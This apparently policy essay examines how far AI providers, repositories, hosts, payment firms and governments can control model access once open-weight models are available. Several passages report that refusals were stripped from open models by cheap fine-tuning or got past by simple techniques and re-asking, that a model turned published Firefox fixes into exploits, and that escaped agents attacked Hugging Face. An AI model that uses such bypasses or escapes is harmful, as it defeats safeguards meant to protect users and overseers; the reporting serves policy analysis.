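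In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether a model's weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should include free-speech protections anyway. These protections would help most against the secret content rules that Conner fears.

Court review can be too slow to help customers who lose access to a model. The appeals court expedited the Pentagon case but still took 200 days from petition to judgment. It refused to suspend the designation in the meantime, citing an active military conflict. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. Customers facing an outage of that length need a court to act within days, and judges are reluctant to do that when the government cites national security.

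Advance notice would help customers sooner. When the Pentagon dropped Claude, it required Anthropic to keep supplying the model for up to six months while the department switched to another. Businesses that used Fable 5 got no time to switch. An immediate cutoff makes sense when attackers are currently using a model in attacks. In less urgent cases, a law could require a few weeks' notice, which would give a pharmacy software firm time to test how a replacement answers questions about sleeping tablets before customers use it.

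None of these limits would bind SpaceX. Its power over Anthropic comes from a contract between the two companies, so Anthropic has to protect itself through the terms it negotiates and the other suppliers it keeps. Anthropic's customers can ask about both, but they have no right to an answer unless their own contracts give them one.

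## How much control is left when developers can switch to open-weight models?

In June 2026, Anthropic cut off everyone's access to Fable 5 in response to a single letter. An open-weight model can't be withdrawn this way because other people already have copies on their own computers. Safety controls at the model provider therefore work only while the models that customers could switch to are worse, cost more or take a long time to adopt. Otherwise, a strict provider loses customers, and its classifiers no longer screen their requests.

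Suppose the pharmacy's software firm pays $60,000 a year for a closed model. At the average prices given earlier, the same number of tokens from open models would cost about $11,000. The firm values the closed model's better answers at $30,000 a year, and switching would cost $40,000 once, for new prompts and tests.

- Advantage of staying in the first year: 30,000 + 40,000 − 49,000 = $21,000
- Yearly gain after switching: 49,000 − 30,000 = $19,000

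The provider can add safety requirements that cost the firm up to $21,000 in the first year before switching becomes cheaper. But over a little more than two years, switching pays for itself even without new requirements.

### How far behind are open models?

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one capability score. Its latest general estimate, from May 2026, is that the best open-weight models are four months behind the best closed ones on average. The difference in score is about the same as that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days open-weight models took to reach scores closed models had already reached. On 3 December, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

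Such figures may overstate how capable open models are. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models trailed by 4 to 6 months on public tests but by 8 to 10 months on tests whose questions are secret. A model may have been trained on public questions, by accident or on purpose, so the secret tests are probably a better guide to how it will handle a leaflet it has never seen.

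Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones conflict on computer hacking, the capability that matters most for safety. The UK's AI Security Institute tested two open models and found them 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). In October, Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* examined a newer model, GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Zhipu released in August. Counting back from that release, Barry's estimate puts GLM-5.3 level with closed models from early in the year, before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. But a congressional report, citing an American AI developer, describes GLM-5.3 as comparable to Mythos Preview at building exploits. Both may be right, since a model can match another at one task and trail it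 on an index of many.

### Cheaper, and already in wide use

AISI also compared costs on security tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is about 45 times less.

Estimates of open-model use vary with the customers they count. Menlo Ventures surveyed American businesses, while Vercel counts tokens that pass through its own gateway. Mozilla published an estimate of real-world use in July. The investor Tunguz and *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026), from a tracking site, both give counts for the router OpenRouter.

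| Where | Open-weight share of use | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses (Menlo Ventures) | 19% | 4% |
| Real-world use (Mozilla) | About a third | 4% |
| One gateway, July 2026 (Vercel) | 36% | Nearly 9% |
| OpenRouter, June 2026 (Tunguz and the tracking site) | 60–69% | No figure |

OpenRouter's customers choose from a long list of models with prices, which probably favours cheap models, while a large bank is more likely to sign a contract with one provider. The gateway and router figures also exclude models that companies run on their own machines.

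### What the House committees found

On 20 November, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's committee on China had spent seven months on it, and three companies had given them documents and briefings. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarises what they learned:

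- Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts.
- DoorDash had put 25 Chinese model families into use at a cost of at least $5,000 each. It could switch away from most of them almost immediately, but one model embedded in a larger system could take six months to replace.
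- Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own Composer 2 model on a base from China's Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base.

Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid any Chinese developer, so their use of Chinese models would not appear in sales figures. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the committees put Chinese models at 41% of a year's downloads from the leading repository. The committees also cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics, a flaw that ordinary tests could easily miss.

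The report makes 12 recommendations, including a standard for tracing where a model came from, an "AI bill of materials" that names the models inside a product, and systematic testing of Chinese models (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The chairmen would also bar these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and they want an American open-weight initiative.

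In an August article, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argued against both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks. A bill of materials would help the pharmacy chain, which may not know which model its assistant runs on. A ban on federal work would bind contractors, who could lose government business, but not criminals. The proposed American alternative would reduce dependence on China, but it would also weaken Anthropic's and OpenAI's position as chokepoints, because developers would have another good model to download.

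### Open models as insurance

Many of the failures described so far can't happen to a firm that holds its own copy of a model. Nobody can retire the copy, change it overnight or order its provider to withdraw it. AISI worries about misuse of open models but counts this stability among their benefits, along with privacy and low cost. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* adds that companies want to inspect and modify what they depend on. Defenders also use open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 while OpenAI's escaped agents were attacking it.

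Open weights secure a firm's access only to the model version it already has. The House report says some newer licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. In July, CNAS (2026) wrote that Beijing would find it increasingly difficult to reconcile openness with security as Chinese models improve.

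Developers who run their own copy of an open-weight model have to repair it themselves, because nobody else can change it. If the pharmacy's model misreads leaflets, the software firm has to notice, find a better version and install it. Open models don't necessarily bring variety, either. Qwen models made up 19% of the 500 most downloaded models in January, so a flaw they share could affect many applications, and no one could fix them all at once.

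### Which controls survive a download

| Control | After somebody downloads the weights |
|---|---|
| Refusals learned in training | Still there, but removable |
| The provider's classifiers, monitoring and account bans | Gone |
| Repairs | Each user has to install them |
| Licence | Matters to people who fear a lawsuit |
| Usage policy | Often missing, and weak unless the licence includes it |

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even by accident, and removing them on purpose is cheap. The House report estimates that $4,400 was enough to cut GLM-5.3's refusals from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. An attacker may not need to retrain the model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor,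 but government testers have seen similar weaknesses in other open models. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that the earlier GLM-5.2 would help to develop exploits, and AISI got around DeepSeek's occasional refusals by asking again.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is harder to undo, because the model then has no hidden skill to uncover. Someone who has the missing material can still train the model on it or paste it into a prompt.

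The best evidence on licences and usage policies comes from *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Nearly all had a model card, the page that describes a model, but only 21.2% of the cards mentioned a usage policy. The more popular models were no better documented than the others.

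Some usage policies conflict with the model's licence. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but the model cards don't mention it, and most of the models carry the Apache 2.0 licence. That licence lets anyone use them for any purpose, so it arguably allows uses the policy forbids, such as fraud. Such permissive licences covered 61.4% of the 500 models. Chae and colleagues left Qwen's policy out of their count. Including it would nearly double the share of models with a policy, to about 40%, but wouldn't make the policy easier to enforce.

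Even a clear policy has legal problems. American courts are reluctant to enforce terms that a user could have found through a link but never accepted. Putting the restrictions in the licence, as Meta does for its Llama models, helps. But a model licence is essentially a copyright licence, and copyright may not protect weights because no human wrote them. The model's developer also has no way to see a violation. The terms still influence the pharmacy's software firm, because its lawyer will read them, but they do nothing to stop an anonymous criminal.

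Chae and colleagues propose standard usage policies, licences written for open models, and safety cards that disclose where a model came from. These would help honest developers know what they are getting, which is also why the House committees want a bill of materials.

### Who else can say no

Model repositories can remove a model or restrict who downloads it. In June 2022, Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from the politics board of the forum 4chan, whose maker had used it to post there. Copies continued to circulate elsewhere. Removal works best in the first hours, before many people have a copy, but the repository's staff know least about the model then. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, too many for its staff to study each one.

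**Hosting companies** keep more control because large models need expensive machines, so many developers rent an open model instead of running it themselves. A host can run classifiers, keep logs and ban customers, much as OpenAI does. But it lacks a reason to be strict, since a competitor can offer the identical model without the filter. A company that releases a model under Apache 2.0 also can't insist on approving hosts, as OpenAI can with the intermediaries that resell its models.

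**Cloud providers** rent out the machines that models run on, so they can cut off a customer whatever model it uses. In September 2025, Microsoft disabled cloud storage and AI services used by a unit in Israel's defence ministry after The Guardian reported mass surveillance of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not read the customer's files. Cutting off a customer this way is slower than using a classifier and requires someone to report the misuse, as journalists did here. A cloud provider usually can't tell from chip usage alone whether a model belongs to a pharmacy or a fraudster.

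**App stores** control the finished product. In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, published a list of apps that could undress people in photographs, and Apple removed 28 of them. The makers of such apps can still run websites, but they lose the easiest way to reach customers and collect payment.

**Payment firms** may have the most effective threat, which is to stop processing a site's payments. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, tightened its rules in 2025 under pressure from payment companies but lost its card processor that May anyway. It then banned all models made to imitate real people, telling users that prospective payment partners required this. Payment firms can apply this pressure without access to weights or prompts. But they don't answer to voters, and they can apply the same pressure to legal content they find embarrassing.

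Governments have less direct power over open weights than they had over Fable 5. The Jamestown Foundation writes that Washington has no legal tool for controlling them. A rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights. The government rescinded the rule before it took effect. The White House's voluntary framework for testing models before release reportedly doesn't cover open models either.

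### Do people switch after a ban?

The clearest and oldest case is AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3. In April 2021 its maker, Latitude, added a filter at OpenAI's urging because some players were generating sexual scenes involving children. Many players were furious because the filter also blocked innocent phrases and moderators could read flagged stories. That June a rival called NovelAI launched using open models from the research group EleutherAI and attracted players who had left. Some of them wanted privacy and others wanted content that OpenAI prohibited, but there is no public count of each group.

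When Civitai banned models of real people, users saved the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where the news site 404 Media counted more than 5,000 in July 2025. These models were already open, so the case shows only that one repository's ban is weak when another doesn't enforce a similar one.

The evidence that the government's cut-off of Fable 5 on 12 June pushed developers to open-weight models is much weaker than the timing suggests. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) shows the open-weight share of tokens rising from 11% in April to 29% in June and 36% in July. But on OpenRouter, open models already had 69% of the tokens Tunguz counted on 2 June, a week before Fable 5 was released. On Vercel's gateway, the July change was concentrated in personal assistants, where Google lost more than half its share, mostly to DeepSeek. Google's models had not been cut off, so price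 is a likelier explanation.

In other cases, the link between closed providers' restrictions and the use of open-weight models is conjecture. OpenAI began blocking its API in China in July 2024, and Chinese companies offered to help affected developers move to their models. Chinese open-weight models later became the world's most popular, but their makers were already working on them, and we can't tell from the offers how many developers accepted. The House report describes an attacker who broke into South Korean banks this autumn with a hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model, but there is no sign that a closed provider had banned the attacker first.

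Some banned users also come back. The operator who gave researchers in unsupported countries access to Claude returned within days of Anthropic's ban, even though open models were available, apparently because Claude's better answers were worth the effort. Routing services could measure how common this is, because they have records of which model a customer calls before and after losing access to another. So far they have published totals rather than data on how individual customers move between models.

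### Two kinds of misuse

Finding unknown flaws in well-defended software needs a very strong model. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it gave access only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. GLM-5.3 followed in August. Access control could not keep this ability from attackers for good, but it gave defenders a head start of several months.

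How much those months help depends on how quickly defenders fix flaws. If they fix 15% of the remaining flaws each month, they will have fixed 39% after three months, 56% after five, and 68% after seven. A provider that keeps its best model away from attackers therefore prevents harm even if an equally capable model is certain to appear later, though it prevents less when the gap is shorter.

Finding a flaw protects users only once they receive the fix. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, had GLM-5.3 study fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped. It turned them into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. A user only had to load a web page for the attacker to read files on their computer. This is easier than finding an unknown flaw because the fix shows where to look. Anthropic's and OpenAI's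 rules don't affect this use of GLM-5.3, but Firefox's developers can shorten the delay between publishing a fix and shipping it.

*Running a dating scam*, by contrast, doesn't require the year's best model, since a weaker one can flirt convincingly. The Chinese dating studio that Anthropic banned had exchanged about 2.4 million messages with its users in two weeks. If each message took 1,000 tokens, including the earlier chat that the model has to reread, those messages used 2.4 billion tokens. At average prices, that costs about $1,680 with closed models and $312 with open ones.

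An open-weight model may not need a hosting company. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best AI models within a year. A scammer can therefore run a model about as good as last year's best at home, where no classifier screens the messages and no host or cloud company sees them.

Anthropic's ban probably delayed the studio and made it change models. The investigation was more useful because it allowed Anthropic to tell Apple and Google about the apps. A studio that starts with an open-weight model avoids that kind of investigation. But it still has to find lonely people, usually through an app store or advertisements, and collect their money, so the companies that run those services can stop it.
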